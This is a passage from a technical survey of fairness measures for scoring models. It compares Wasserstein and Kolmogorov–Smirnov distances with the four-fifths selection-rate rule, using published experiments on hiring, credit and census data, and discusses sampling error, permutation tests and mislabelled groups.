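This average gives strict thresholds more influence than W1 does. The twenty applicants' average over thresholds from 0 to 70 is 0.18, and more than half of it comes from thresholds between 60 and 70. Those same ten points account for only a third of the area under the rate gap. Above 70 no protected applicant passes, so the logarithm is infinite and the auditor has to stop there or cap the logarithm.

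Franks and Miroshnikov write their absolute log ratio using the distribution functions, which give the share of each group at or below the threshold. When a higher score is better, these shares are rejection rates. To average the adverse impact ratio, the auditor has to replace them with selection rates. Otherwise, the measure will be most sensitive to disparities at lenient thresholds.

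## What experiments have found about disagreement

On real data, ratio tests and measures of the whole score range mostly agree, but they differ on particular groups and on how much a correction has reduced disparities. Few experiments report both a Wasserstein distance (W1) and a selection-rate ratio for the same model, so some of the evidence comes from similar measures, such as rate gaps and average ratios.

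### Ten hiring models and two thresholds

Filippi and colleagues, who work at the auditing firm Holistic AI, obtained data from a recruitment company that had trained ten models to score candidates from 0 to 100. The company turned each score into a yes or no at a threshold of 50. The data covered 77,460 candidates whose gender and ethnicity were known. Testing each model for both attributes gave 20 settings.

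In each setting, Filippi and colleagues calculated every group's selection-rate ratio at 50, the threshold the company used, and at the median score, the threshold in New York's Local Law 144. They counted a disagreement if at least one group was below 0.8 at one threshold but not at the other. They expected little difference, because the two thresholds coincide when scores are spread symmetrically around 50. They found four disagreements, all concerning ethnicity. In three of them, the group fell below 0.8 only at 50, so an audit at the median would have missed it.

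| Model | Group whose verdict changes | Ratio of mean scores | Ratio at the median | Ratio at 50 | AucDI | PfDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black | 0.86 | 0.800 | 0.786 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| 2 | Asian | 0.93 | 0.799 | 0.912 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Two or more ethnicities | 0.89 | 0.852 | 0.746 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Two or more ethnicities | 0.90 | 0.879 | 0.775 | 0.84 | 0.66 |

AucDI is the average ratio over all possible shares of rejected candidates, and PfDI is the proportion of those shares at which the group passes.

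The disagreement over model 1 is trivial, since the two ratios differ by only 0.014 and lie on either side of 0.8. In the other three cases, the ratio changes by more than 0.1. Model 2's ratios are higher at 50, the threshold in use, than at the median for every group except Black candidates, whose ratio is 1 at both thresholds because they have the highest selection rate. This would be expected if more than half of the candidates scored above 50. For models 3 and 5, the ratios are lower at 50 than at the median, which suggests that fewer than half did.

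A stricter threshold does not fully explain the results for candidates of two or more ethnicities. When the threshold moves from the median to 50, their ratio drops by 0.106 under model 3, compared with 0.02 to 0.03 for the Black, Hispanic and white groups. Under model 5, it drops by 0.103, compared with at most 0.035 for any other group. An unusually large share of this group must have scored between the two thresholds. If the group was small, a modest number of people could have produced the whole effect.

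The tables for these four models give 20 results, one per model for each of five ethnic groups. Four of the 20 fail the four-fifths rule at the company's threshold. The other measures, each with a limit of 0.8, differ greatly in how many of those four they flag.

| Measure | Failures at 50 that it flags | Groups it flags that pass at 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of mean scores | 0 of 4 | 0 |
| Ratio at the median | 1 of 4 | 1 |
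| AucDI | 2 of 4 | 0 |
| PfDI | 4 of 4 | 3 |

Averaging over the whole range therefore missed half of the failures at the threshold in use. It flagged Black candidates under models 1 and 3 but neither failure among candidates of two or more ethnicities, because their better ratios at other thresholds offset the bad one at 50. PfDI flagged all four failures but also gave three warnings about groups that passed, including white candidates under model 2, whose ratio at 50 was 0.97. Filippi and colleagues published the tables for these four models because two of the measures had disagreed, so these counts exaggerate how often the measures disagree in general. In the other 16 settings, the median and the real threshold gave the same result for every group.

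In Model 5, the order of two groups also depended on the measure. Black candidates had a lower mean score than candidates of two or more ethnicities (0.88 of the white group's mean, compared with 0.90) and a lower average ratio (0.82 compared with 0.84). At the company's threshold, however, the ratio for Black candidates was 0.83, which passed the test, while the other group's was 0.78, which failed. Filippi and colleagues did not calculate W1, which might have ranked the two groups either way because the difference in means is only a lower limit on it.

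Filippi and colleagues recommend computing several measures. For a company that always uses a threshold of 50, the selection-rate ratio at that threshold is enough. The other measures would become useful if the company changed its threshold or sold the scores to employers who set their own.

### Penalising the gap in average scores

Correcting a model is a stricter test of whether two measures agree, because it shows how reducing one affects the other. Han and colleagues did this with four US census datasets, three for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 and one, with 3.2 million records, for predicting whether someone has a job. On each dataset, they trained one neural network without correction, one with a penalty on the difference between the groups' mean scores, and one with adversarial training, in which another network tries to guess people's group from their scores.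 They repeated everything on ten random splits of the data.

The averages for employment, comparing men and women, are in percentage points. The area between the density curves can be as high as 200.

| | No correction | Penalty on mean gap | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in mean scores | 6.73 | 0.39 | 0.82 |
| Rate gap at a threshold of 0.5 | 5.49 | 1.02 | 1.15 |
| Area between distribution functions (W1) | 7.12 | 3.30 | 0.97 |
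| Area between density curves | 42.2 | 22.4 | 3.7 |
| Accuracy | 81.8 | 81.6 | 77.7 |

The penalty on the mean gap removes more than 80% of the rate gap at the 0.5 threshold, with almost no loss of accuracy. It removes only about half of the disparity measured by W1. After the correction, the average gap over all thresholds was still about three times the gap at 0.5.

The remaining W1 of 3.30 and mean gap of 0.39 imply that the positive and negative parts of W1 were roughly 1.8 and 1.5 points. The penalty made the groups' distributions cross, so each sex had the higher selection rate at some thresholds, and the two advantages were almost equal in total. Moving the threshold later could bring back a selection-rate gap in either direction.

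The ranking of the two corrections also depends on the measure. The penalised model has a slightly smaller rate gap than the adversarial model, though the difference is well within the variation between runs. The adversarial model's W1 is less than a third of the penalised model's.

Han and colleagues report gaps, not ratios, but a gap fails the four-fifths rule only if it is more than a fifth of the higher selection rate. The uncorrected employment model would therefore fail only if it predicted employment for fewer than 27% of the sex with the higher rate, and the penalised model only if it did so for fewer than 5%. Both would probably pass, because employment is common. For these two models, W1 detects a difference that the ratio test would probably miss at a score cutoff of 0.5.

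On the other data sets, the penalty on the mean gap had a different balance of effects.

| Data and attribute | Reduction in rate gap at 0.5 | Reduction in W1 |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (income), race | 26% | 46% |
| KDD Census (income), race | 39% | 78% |
| KDD Census (income), sex | 71% | 83% |
| ACS-Income, race | 68% | 67% |
| ACS-Income, sex | 77% | 80% |
| ACS-Employment, sex | 81% | 54% |

Both measures improved every time, which is some reassurance for developers who can monitor only one. The improvements were similar for ACS-Income but far apart elsewhere, and neither measure consistently showed the larger one. On the KDD Census data, W1 fell by 78% but the rate gap between racial groups fell by only half as much, so an auditor could not have inferred the second reduction from the first. The two measures agreed much more closely with adversarial training, which reduced the rate gap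 by 79% to 97% and W1 by 86% to 95% in the same six comparisons, while accuracy dropped by 1.2 to 5.5 percentage points.

The clearest conflict with the four-fifths rule comes from the Adult data with men and women as the groups. The uncorrected model failed the rule because its selection rates differed by 21.8 points, and any gap above 20 points fails. The penalty almost equalised the mean scores but left a rate gap of 15.6 points. To pass with that gap, the model would have to predict a high income for at least 78% of men. Only about a quarter of the people in the data have a high income, so a model that predicted it that often could not have reached the 85% accuracy that Han and colleagues report. The corrected model therefore almost certainly still failed the rule.

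Even with a gap of 0.3 points, the adversarial model could fail the ratio test, because it predicted a low income for almost everyone. It would fail if it predicted a high income for fewer than 1.6% of men.

Han and colleagues found even larger conflicts between measures when they trained models on more than 200,000 face images to predict which faces people had labelled attractive. In one set of results, the penalty on the mean gap cut the rate gap by 95%, from 44.2 to 2.1 points, and W1 by 61%, from 44.1 to 17.2, but increased the area between the density curves by 41%, from 46.7 to 65.7. Accuracy fell from 79% to 66%.

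In the second set of results for the same images, the penalty cut the mean gap from 41.9 to 2.0 points and W1 roughly in half, to 22.4. The rate gap fell only from 42.2 to 30.0, so the corrected model was still certain to fail the four-fifths rule. The threshold test was therefore stricter than W1 here, although it had been far more lenient in the first set.

These experiments are better evidence about mean gaps than about W1, because none of the models had a penalty on W1. Han and colleagues also trained the adversarial models for 40 rounds and the others for 10, so part of the difference between the two corrections may come from the amount of training.

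An example in their paper shows how the same scores can pass a selection-rate test at one threshold and fail it at another. Two people in one group score 0.35 and 0.55, and two in the other score 0.45 and 0.65. At a threshold of 0.5, one person from each group passes, so the gap in selection rates is zero and the ratio is 1. At 0.6, nobody from the first group passes and half of the second does, so the gap is 0.5 (the paper incorrectly gives 0.67) and the ratio is zero. W1 is 0.1 whatever the threshold.

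### Moving the distributions together

A developer can also reduce the distance directly by shifting each group's scores towards a common distribution. Zehlike, Hacker and Wiedemann (2017), in *Matching Code and Law*, propose a method for this and measure how it changes representation at each cut-off. The common distribution is the groups' barycentre, calculated here from squared distances. A setting θ determines how far the scores move. At θ = 0 they don't change, at θ = 0.5 they move halfway, and at θ = 1 every group should end up with the common distribution.

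In theory, moving halfway halves the difference between any two groups at every quantile, so it also halves W1. The effect on selection is harder to predict. Zehlike and colleagues tested it on artificial scores for 100,000 people in six groups of about equal size. They ranked everyone and selected the top 1,000, the top 2,000 and so on. At each cut-off, they divided each group's share of the people selected by its share of the population.

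This figure is close to a selection-rate ratio but is higher for a disadvantaged group, because it compares the group with a population that includes the group itself. For a group that makes up a sixth of the population, a value of 0.8 corresponds to a selection-rate ratio of about 0.77 against the other five groups combined, and the ratio against the most successful group would be lower. The table gives the share of the population that must be selected before each of the three disadvantaged groups reaches 0.8.

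| Group | Original scores | Halfway (θ = 0.5) | Fully moved (θ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least disadvantaged | 53% | 46% | 5% |
| In between | 64% | 60% | 27% |
| Most disadvantaged | 95% | 93% | 91% |

Halving the distance barely changed the result. An employer who selected 40% of applicants would have fallen short for all three groups both before and after the change. Bell curves behave similarly. With a standard deviation of 10 and means 10 points apart, a model passes the four-fifths rule only if it selects at least 96% of the unprotected group. Halving the difference to 5 points lowers that figure to 81%, so a selective employer would still fail. At 2 points, the model passes at 36% or more. The ratio improves most as the last part of the distance closes.

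Zehlike and colleagues suggest that a decision-maker can choose θ so that the scores satisfy the "80 percent rule" without full parity. Their results show that this works only if the cut-off is known. In their data, an intermediate θ that was enough for an employer who takes half the applicants could be much too low for one who takes a tenth.

The last column is more surprising. If all six groups had the same distribution, each would reach 0.8 at any cut-off, but the most disadvantaged group still needed 91%. Zehlike and colleagues attribute such failures to translating continuous mathematics into a computer program, which works poorly for groups that are small or whose scores vary little. This group had more than 16,000 members, so low variation is a more plausible cause than small size. The original scores are whole numbers. If most of a group shares a few of them, a method that gives people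 with equal scores the same new score can move most of the group to only a few new values. The distributions could then be very close in W1 and still produce poor ratios at strict cut-offs.

The second test used real law school admission test scores from 21,792 US law students, fewer than 6% of whom were Black. With the original scores, the ratio for Black students reached 0.8 only at rank 21,300, when a school would be admitting nearly 98% of all the students. In a class of the top 500, the ratio was below 0.2, which means fewer than six Black students when proportional representation would mean almost 30.

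After the full move, a school that admitted 500 students would have had a ratio of about 1 and no disparity to report, while one that admitted 800 would have been below 0.8 with the same scores. The ratio was above 0.8 at rank 100, fell below it, and was above it again from 400 to 600, from 1,200 to 6,500 and from 7,600 onwards. At the strictest cut-offs, a few students can cause such swings, since proportional representation among the top 200 would be fewer than twelve Black students.

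The full move also changed who ranked highest. Zehlike and colleagues measured the loss in ranking quality with a standard score that gives more weight to the top places. The score fell by up to 10.1% on the artificial data and 1.2% on the law school data. These figures assume that the original scores were perfectly correct, so the real loss would be smaller if those scores were biased or inaccurate.

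### Comparing correction methods by different measures

Developers often use a disparity measure to choose between methods, and the choice of measure can matter here too. Franks and Miroshnikov, of the lender Discover Financial Services, compared five ways of correcting a trained model. They plotted each method's trade-off between performance and disparity twice, first using prediction error and W1. The second plot used the AUC, which measures how well a model ranks people, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance, which is the largest gap in selection rates at any threshold.

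On census income data for 48,842 people, a simple method that adjusted the score by adding a separate term for each input did about as well as the best of the five methods in the first plot. In the second plot, it did only about as well as a method that had been clearly worse in the first. The methods ranked similarly in both plots on two artificial data sets, and all five performed about equally on the COMPAS data. The income result could mean that the simple method lowered the average gap more than the largest one. It does not prove this, because the plots also measure performance differently, and changing from prediction error to AUC could by itself reorder the methods.

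Franks and Miroshnikov define the adverse impact ratio, but their main results use only W1 and KS. Other research also tends to compare distances with rate gaps and leave out the ratio. *Fairness Through Matching* (2025), for instance, compares the rate gap at one threshold with W1, KS and total variation. This limits what these comparisons can show about the four-fifths rule, since the same gap can pass or fail the rule depending on the selection rate.

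One proposal is to measure disagreement itself. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) defines a Fairness Disagreement Index for a set of measures that includes the Wasserstein distance as well as differences in accuracy. It first rescales each measure so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. For two measures i and j and K groups, the disagreement is then

D = (1/K) Σ |M̃ᵢ(g) − M̃ⱼ(g)|

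where M̃ᵢ(g) is the rescaled value of measure i for group g. A result of 0 means that the two measures rate all groups alike.

Using the index to compare ratios with distances would require reversing one of them first, because a higher ratio is better and a higher distance is worse. Otherwise, two measures in perfect agreement would appear to conflict. The rescaling also discards the size of a disparity, so ratios of 0.97 and 0.99 become 0 and 1, as would ratios of 0.40 and 0.99. With only two groups, any measure that differs between them is rescaled to 0 and 1, so two such measures can only agree completely or disagree completely. Because the index has no threshold such as 0.8, an auditor cannot use it to determine whether two measures would lead to different verdicts.

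### Distance penalties and decisions at one threshold

For a lender, the most practical question is whether penalizing W1 during training improves the selection-rate ratio at the threshold in use, but there is little evidence on this. The closest is *Learning with Differentially Private (Sliced) Wasserstein Gradients* (2025), which presents a way to train models with Wasserstein penalties while adding noise to protect the privacy of the people in the data. As the penalty's weight increased, the groups' score histograms moved closer together and the disparity between the groups' decisions on test data fell, but so did accuracy.

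The paper calls this disparity "disparate impact", but its measure falls as bias decreases, whereas the ratio in the four-fifths rule rises towards 1. The experiment therefore suggests that a smaller distance tends to bring fairer decisions, but it does not show how large a penalty a model needs to pass the rule.

In credit, *findr*, a paper by academics in Edinburgh and Berlin, provides the broadest evidence on the distance alone. It tested models trained with a Wasserstein penalty on eight public data sets with between 1,000 and 233,154 borrowers. It measured the distance between borrowers aged 25 and under and older ones, separately for people who defaulted and people who did not, and added the two distances together. A strong enough penalty could bring the total close to zero on several data sets, but the loss in AUC varied widely. On credit-card data from Taiwan, the total fell from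 about 0.08 to nearly zero, and the AUC fell from 0.774 without a penalty to 0.665 with a strong one. On a set of vehicle loans, the AUC fell from 0.641 to 0.513, barely better than guessing.

*findr* reports no selection-rate ratios in its main results, and it warns that the penalty does not guarantee a particular level of fairness at every threshold. One reason to take the warning seriously is that a model can reduce W1 by bringing the groups' ranks closer together or by making everyone's scores more alike. On PAKDD 2010, one of the eight data sets, stronger penalties made the model worse at ranking borrowers but improved its average squared error, and the paper suggests that the model's predictions had become less extreme.

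Making scores less extreme can worsen the ratio if the threshold stays the same. In the earlier example of bell curves with means of 50 and 48 and a standard deviation of 10, W1 is 2 points and the ratio at a threshold of 60 is 0.73. If a penalty moves every score halfway towards 50, the means become 50 and 49, the standard deviation becomes 5, and W1 falls to 1 point. At a threshold of 60, the lender then selects 2.3% of the unprotected group and 1.4% of the protected group, so the ratio falls to 0.61. Lowering the threshold to 55 would only bring the ratio back to 0.73, so the smaller distance doesn't help the protected group at either threshold.

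A lender that trains with such a penalty should therefore check the selection-rate ratio afterwards at the threshold it will use for the new scores. Becker and colleagues' rank-standardised distance would also help, because such shrinking does not change it.

Developers can also correct the ratio without changing the scores, which leaves every distance between the groups' scores unchanged. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* tests one such tool, ThresholdOptimizer, which chooses decision rules for each group after training. In lending data grouped by income, the tool brought two ratios of predicted default rates to 0.973 and 0.992, almost exact parity.

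As with the agricultural businesses, the tool achieved this by flagging far more people. With one of the models, the share flagged as likely to default rose from under 4% to about 40% in every income quartile, although only 20% of borrowers in the data defaulted. If the lender refused everyone flagged, it would have approved more than 96% of each quartile before the correction and about 60% after it. The ratio of approval rates between any two quartiles was therefore above 0.96 even before the correction, which would mainly have led to many more refusals.

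## Sampling error and statistical tests

A measured Wasserstein distance (W1) is almost never zero, even when a model's scores have the same distribution in both groups. An auditor sees only a sample of each group, and two samples from one population nearly always differ somewhere on the scale. Chance can make the difference between two selection rates positive or negative, so these errors average out over repeated samples. W1 adds up the sizes of the gaps along the whole scale and ignores their signs, so chance differences accumulate.

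The effect is easy to estimate for scores spread evenly from 0 to 1. With n people in each sample, the difference between the two samples' shares at or below t has a standard deviation of √(2t(1 − t)/n). The average size of a bell-shaped error is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times its standard deviation, and the area under √(t(1 − t)) between 0 and 1 is π/8. Therefore

average W1 ≈ √(2/π) × √(2/n) × π/8 ≈ 0.44/√n

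Two samples of 100 from the same distribution have an average W1 of about 0.044, and two samples of 1,000 have an average of about 0.014, although the true distance is zero. This average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes (2018) note in *A Central Limit Theorem for L_p transportation cost* that the distance between a sample and its own population shrinks at the same rate for a wide range of distributions.

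Small groups therefore look more unequal than they are. If the groups differ in size, √(1/n + 1/m) replaces √(2/n), and the size of the smaller group largely determines the result. Suppose an auditor compares 10,000 unprotected applicants with a group of 2,000 and a group of 50, and the model's scores have the same distribution in all three. The average measured distance is 0.008 for the group of 2,000 and 0.044 for the group of 50. An auditor who ranked groups by W1 would tend to rank the smallest ones as the most unequal.

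The inflation is greatest when the true distance is small. Two samples of 100 from the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of 10 points, have an average W1 of about 1.8 points. If the true means are 50 and 48, as in the earlier example, the average measured distance is about 2.5 points instead of 2. When the means are 10 points apart, there is hardly any inflation, because the sample gaps nearly all have the same sign.

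### Intervals for ratios

Chance can move a selection-rate ratio a long way in either direction. Suppose an employer selects 50 of 100 unprotected applicants and 40 of 100 protected ones, so the ratio is 0.80. The standard error of its logarithm is

√((1 − 0.4)/40 + (1 − 0.5)/50) ≈ 0.158

Dividing and multiplying 0.80 by e^(1.96 × 0.158), or about 1.36, gives a 95% interval of 0.59 to 1.09. The data are therefore consistent with both a serious disparity and no disparity. With 1,000 people in each group, the interval would be 0.73 to 0.88, which still includes values above and below the four-fifths threshold.

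Low selection rates make the interval much wider. If the employer selects 10 of 100 people from one group and 8 of 100 from the other, the interval runs from 0.33 to 1.94. At these rates, the employer would need about 820 people in each group to match the precision of the first example.

In *Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning*, Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2018) calculated 95% confidence intervals for the ratio in three familiar data sets. They treated the ratio as a function of four sample averages and used the delta method to convert the uncertainty in those averages into uncertainty in the ratio. The resulting intervals are symmetric around the estimate. For the employer above, the interval would be 0.55 to 1.05.

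| Data and groups | What the ratio compares | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, women and men | Recorded high incomes | 0.36 | 0.34–0.39 |
| Adult, women and men | Logistic regression's predictions | 0.25 | 0.21–0.30 |
| Adult, women and men | Random forest's predictions | 0.32 | 0.27–0.37 |
| Adult, foreign and native origin | Recorded high incomes | 0.60 | 0.55–0.64 |
| German credit, by origin | Favourable credit outcomes | 0.77 | 0.68–0.87 |
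| COMPAS, non-Caucasian and Caucasian | Recorded outcomes | 0.76 | 0.72–0.81 |
| COMPAS, non-Caucasian and Caucasian | Score's predictions | 0.71 | 0.68–0.74 |

Besse and colleagues conclude that both income models reinforce the disparity in the recorded incomes. The intervals clearly support this for the regression, but the random forest's interval overlaps the one for recorded incomes. Besse and colleagues also call the disparity in the COMPAS data low, although the interval for the score is entirely below 0.8.

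For the German data, they conclude that the figures do not show discrimination, because the interval includes 0.8. That conclusion depends on where the burden of proof lies. The interval excludes 1, so there is good evidence of some disparity, but it does not establish that the true ratio is above 0.8. The formal test that Besse and colleagues describe starts by assuming that the ratio is at or below the limit, and the German data would not be enough to reject that assumption.

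### Testing a distance by shuffling

To find out whether chance could explain a measured distance, an auditor can use a permutation test:

1. Calculate the distance between the two real groups.
2. Pool all the scores and deal them out at random into two groups of the original sizes.
3. Calculate the distance between the shuffled groups.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 10,000.
5. Find the share of shuffles that give a distance at least as large as the real one. This share is the p-value.

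The twenty job applicants can be split into two groups of ten in 184,756 ways, few enough to check them all. The average W1 across these splits is 9.5 points, slightly more than the 9 points between the real groups. About 63% of the splits give a distance of 9 points or more, and none gives less than 5. The scores therefore provide no evidence that the model treats the groups differently. If ten times as many people had the same pattern of scores, the average W1 across random splits would fall to about 2.8 points, and a distance of 9 would hardly ever arise by chance.

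The auditor can also report the distances from the shuffles as a benchmark beside the measured distance. Subtracting their average from the measured distance would overcorrect when the groups really differ, because sampling error then inflates the distance less.

Sample size helps explain why the earlier distance of 0.048 between women and men who were good risks in the German credit data was not significant. If the test set contained about 60 such women and 150 such men, chance alone would produce an average distance of roughly 0.05.

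The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance, the largest gap in selection rates at any threshold, has a standard test that needs no shuffling. For finely graded scores and reasonably large groups, the 5% critical value is about 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m), where n and m are the group sizes. With 100 people in each group, this is 0.19, so an auditor who finds a largest gap of 18 percentage points cannot rule out chance at the 5% level. Small samples inflate the KS distance. With 100 people in each group, it averages about 0.12 when the true distance is zero.

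| People in each group | Average W1 by chance, scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 | KS critical value | 95% interval for a ratio of 0.80, selection rates of 50% and 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.044 | 0.19 | 0.59–1.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.061 | 0.73–0.88 |
| 10,000 | 0.0044 | 0.019 | 0.78–0.83 |

### When shuffling gives the wrong answer

Shuffling group labels assumes that the two groups have identical score distributions. This suits W1 and KS, which are zero only when the distributions are identical. But DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020) explain in *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* that it can mislead an auditor who is testing a narrower claim, such as equal means. They warn that some open-source fairness software uses permutation tests that are not valid for their stated purpose.

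In the earlier example, two groups both average 50 but have standard deviations of 14 and 6. If a sample has 100 people from the wide group and 900 from the narrow one, the difference between the sample means has a standard error of 1.41 points. Shuffling fills both groups mostly with people from the narrow one, so the standard error appears to be only 0.76. A test designed to give a false alarm 5% of the time would give one about 29% of the time. With 900 people from the wide group and 100 from the narrow one, the test overstates the standard error and would almost never reject.

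The remedy is to studentise the difference, which means dividing it by a standard error calculated separately from each group's spread, in both the real data and every shuffle. DiCiccio and colleagues prove that a studentised test also works in large samples for differences in the area under the ROC curve (AUC). It also limits the risk of identifying the wrong group as disadvantaged. A test of W1 cannot show which group is disadvantaged, because a significant distance may come from a difference in spread alone.

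Selection rates are easier to test because a single rate fully describes a yes-or-no decision. If two groups have equal rates, their distributions are identical, so ordinary shuffling of group labels is valid. To compare people with the same true outcome, the auditor can shuffle labels separately among people with the good outcome and among those with the bad one. The test then remains valid even if the groups have different rates of the good outcome.

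### Significance and size

A p-value depends on the number of people as well as on the disparity. Becker and colleagues found calibration gaps of about 0.3 on the German credit data that were not significant, while gaps of about 0.05 on the much larger Adult data were all significant (p < 0.01). With a million people per group, a difference of 0.1 points between the means of two bell curves with a standard deviation of 10 would be highly significant, but at a threshold in the middle of the scale, the selection rates would differ by only 0.4 percentage points and their ratio would be 0.99.

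An auditor therefore also has to judge how large a distance matters. No legal or regulatory limit for W1 or KS appears to have a standing comparable to the 0.8 threshold for the ratio. Becker and colleagues advise against using any hard limit to label models fair or unfair, and say that any limit someone does need should depend on the task.

If the auditor can justify a limit on the distance, del Barrio and colleagues offer a way to test whether the true distance is below it. The test assumes the distance is at or above the limit unless the data show otherwise, so a small sample makes it harder for the model to pass. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 10, the measured W2 (the version of the distance based on squared differences) is 3 points, and the limit is 5. The model passes at the 5% level with 100 people in each group but not with 50, because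 the smaller sample gives a less precise estimate.

The same theory gives a confidence interval for the distance, under some conditions on the distributions. The theorem covers W2 and other versions that give extra weight to large differences, but not W1. It also requires the true distance to be above zero, so the interval cannot replace a permutation test of exact parity. Small samples can also make the interval unreliable. In one simulation with 50 people in each group, the estimated variance was 5.98 when the true value was 4.

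### Measures that need smoothing

W1 and KS use distribution functions, which an auditor can calculate by counting the people at or below each score. Total variation and other measures based on densities require the auditor to smooth finely graded scores first. Smoothing replaces each score with a bump, and the auditor must choose the bump's width, called the bandwidth. If the bumps are very narrow, they barely overlap and even groups with identical distributions look different, while very wide bumps blur real differences.

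Estimating the density curves also makes the error shrink more slowly as the sample grows. Han and colleagues show that the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/N for ABCC, which equals W1, and to 1/N^(4/5) for ABPC, the area between the density curves. Halving the typical error therefore takes four times as many people for ABCC and almost six times as many for ABPC. ABCC also had the lowest relative error in their simulations.

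Their adversarial model for the Adult data, with sex as the protected attribute, shows how unstable a density measure can be. Over ten runs, ABPC averaged 87.9 points on a scale from 0 to 200, with a standard deviation of 43.2. The rate gap averaged 0.3 points, with a standard deviation of 0.7. Nearly all the scores were close together, so each density had a narrow peak, and a slight shift in one peak changes the overlap a great deal. Each run used a new split of the data and a newly trained model, so estimation error accounts for only part of the variation. For the uncorrected model, the standard deviation was 0.9 points.

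### Distances between data sets

Some newer tests use a Wasserstein distance to measure how far the whole data set, including people's characteristics, is from another possible data set. Their results do not estimate the distance between two groups' scores.

Li, Park and Dao Duc (2025), in *Wasserstein Projection Distance for Fairness Testing of Regression Models*, measure the smallest change to the data that would make a model meet a fairness standard. They assign a distance to any change in a person's characteristics or outcome, and an infinite distance to a change in group. The test statistic is the square of the smallest distance needed to meet the standard, and it is zero if the model already meets it.

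Their main standard is equal average predictions. For a linear regression, the formula then simplifies to

statistic = D² × p₀ × p₁ ÷ ‖ρ‖²

where D is the difference between the groups' mean predictions, p₀ and p₁ are the groups' shares of the sample, and ‖ρ‖ is the length of the vector of regression coefficients. Despite its name, the test therefore detects only a difference in means. For the two groups of four with equal averages, the statistic would be zero, although W1 between their scores is 20 points.

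In simulations, Li and colleagues found that their test detected differences more often than a permutation test in samples of more than 90 people, and gave fewer false alarms in almost all settings. The permutation test did slightly better for small differences. They also applied their test to models that predict students' final grades on a scale from 0 to 20. For mathematics, no model showed a significant difference between girls and boys. Li and colleagues call those models statistically fair, which overstates the result because a test can miss a real difference. For Portuguese, every difference was significant, including one of only 0.07 grade points.

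Certified audits deal with the possibility that future applicants will differ from those in the sample. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, first show that ordinary audits are unstable. They drew 10,000 samples of 1,000 people from each of eight data sets and recalculated measures such as the rate gap for each sample. The results varied widely, even when the model stayed the same.

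Their method calculates the largest disparity that could occur in any data set within a chosen Wasserstein distance of the sample. In the simplest version, each person's data can move by up to a distance δ. Suppose the score is the only input, and scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 10 and means of 50 for the unprotected group and 48 for the protected group. At a threshold of 60, the selection rates differ by 4.4 percentage points. If each score can move by up to one point, the gap is largest when unprotected applicants just below the threshold move above it and protected applicants just above it move below. The gap is then 8.7 percentage points, the same as if the threshold were 59 for the unprotected group and 61 for the protected group.

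Certification is harder when one group is much smaller than the other. A simple upper limit on the increase is the share of all people within δ of the decision boundary, divided by the smaller group's share of the population. If 1% of people are that close, the limit is 2 percentage points when the groups are the same size and 20 points when one group is 5% of the population.

Ehyaei and colleagues prove that, with enough data and under certain assumptions, the worst-case disparity calculated from the sample is very likely to be at least as large as the true disparity. This guarantee covers changes in people's characteristics but assumes that the mix of groups and true outcomes stays the same, so it would not cover a recession that raised one group's default rate.

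### Missing and inferred group labels

Both of these methods, like the ordinary tests, treat group labels as correct. But auditors often lack labels for some or all people in their data. If people withhold their group for reasons unrelated to their scores, the auditor mainly loses precision, but if low scorers are less likely to report their group, both kinds of measure can be badly wrong.

Suppose that, in the twenty-person example, the two protected applicants who scored 20 and 30 do not state their group, so the auditor leaves them out. At a threshold of 60, the protected group's selection rate rises from 0.5 to 0.625, and the selection-rate ratio rises from 0.83 to 1.04. W1 falls from 9 points to 6.5. The protected group now appears to have a slight advantage by the ratio, but W1 is still sizeable.

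Outside mortgage lending, US lenders mostly have no record of applicants' race, so auditors often infer it from surnames and home addresses. Suppose 20% of the people labelled protected are really unprotected, 5% of those labelled unprotected are really protected, and these errors are unrelated to scores within each true group. Each labelled group is then a mixture of the two real ones, and every rate gap shrinks by the same factor:

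measured gap = (1 − 0.20 − 0.05) × true gap = 0.75 × true gap

Apart from sampling error, W1, KS and total variation also shrink by a quarter. The selection-rate ratio moves towards 1 by an amount that depends on the selection rates. For example, true rates of 50% and 39% give a ratio of 0.78, which fails the four-fifths rule, but the labelled groups have rates of 49.5% and 41.2%, which give a passing ratio of 0.83. Detecting the smaller gap with the same reliability also takes about 1.8 times as many people.

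Many auditors weight each person by their estimated probability of belonging to each group instead of assigning them a single label. This still mixes the groups, because someone with a 60% probability of being in the protected group counts as 0.6 of a person in that group, whichever group they actually belong to.

Errors in inferred group membership can exaggerate a disparity when they are correlated with scores. Suppose half of the protected group live in segregated neighbourhoods and average 45 points, while the other half live elsewhere and average 57. The whole group then averages 51, which is 9 points below an unprotected average of 60. If inference from addresses identifies only the first half, and the unprotected group is so large that including the other half barely changes its average, the measured difference in means is about 15 points. W1 is at least as large, and the selection-rate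 ratio would usually look worse than it is. More data would make these estimates more precise but would not reduce the bias.
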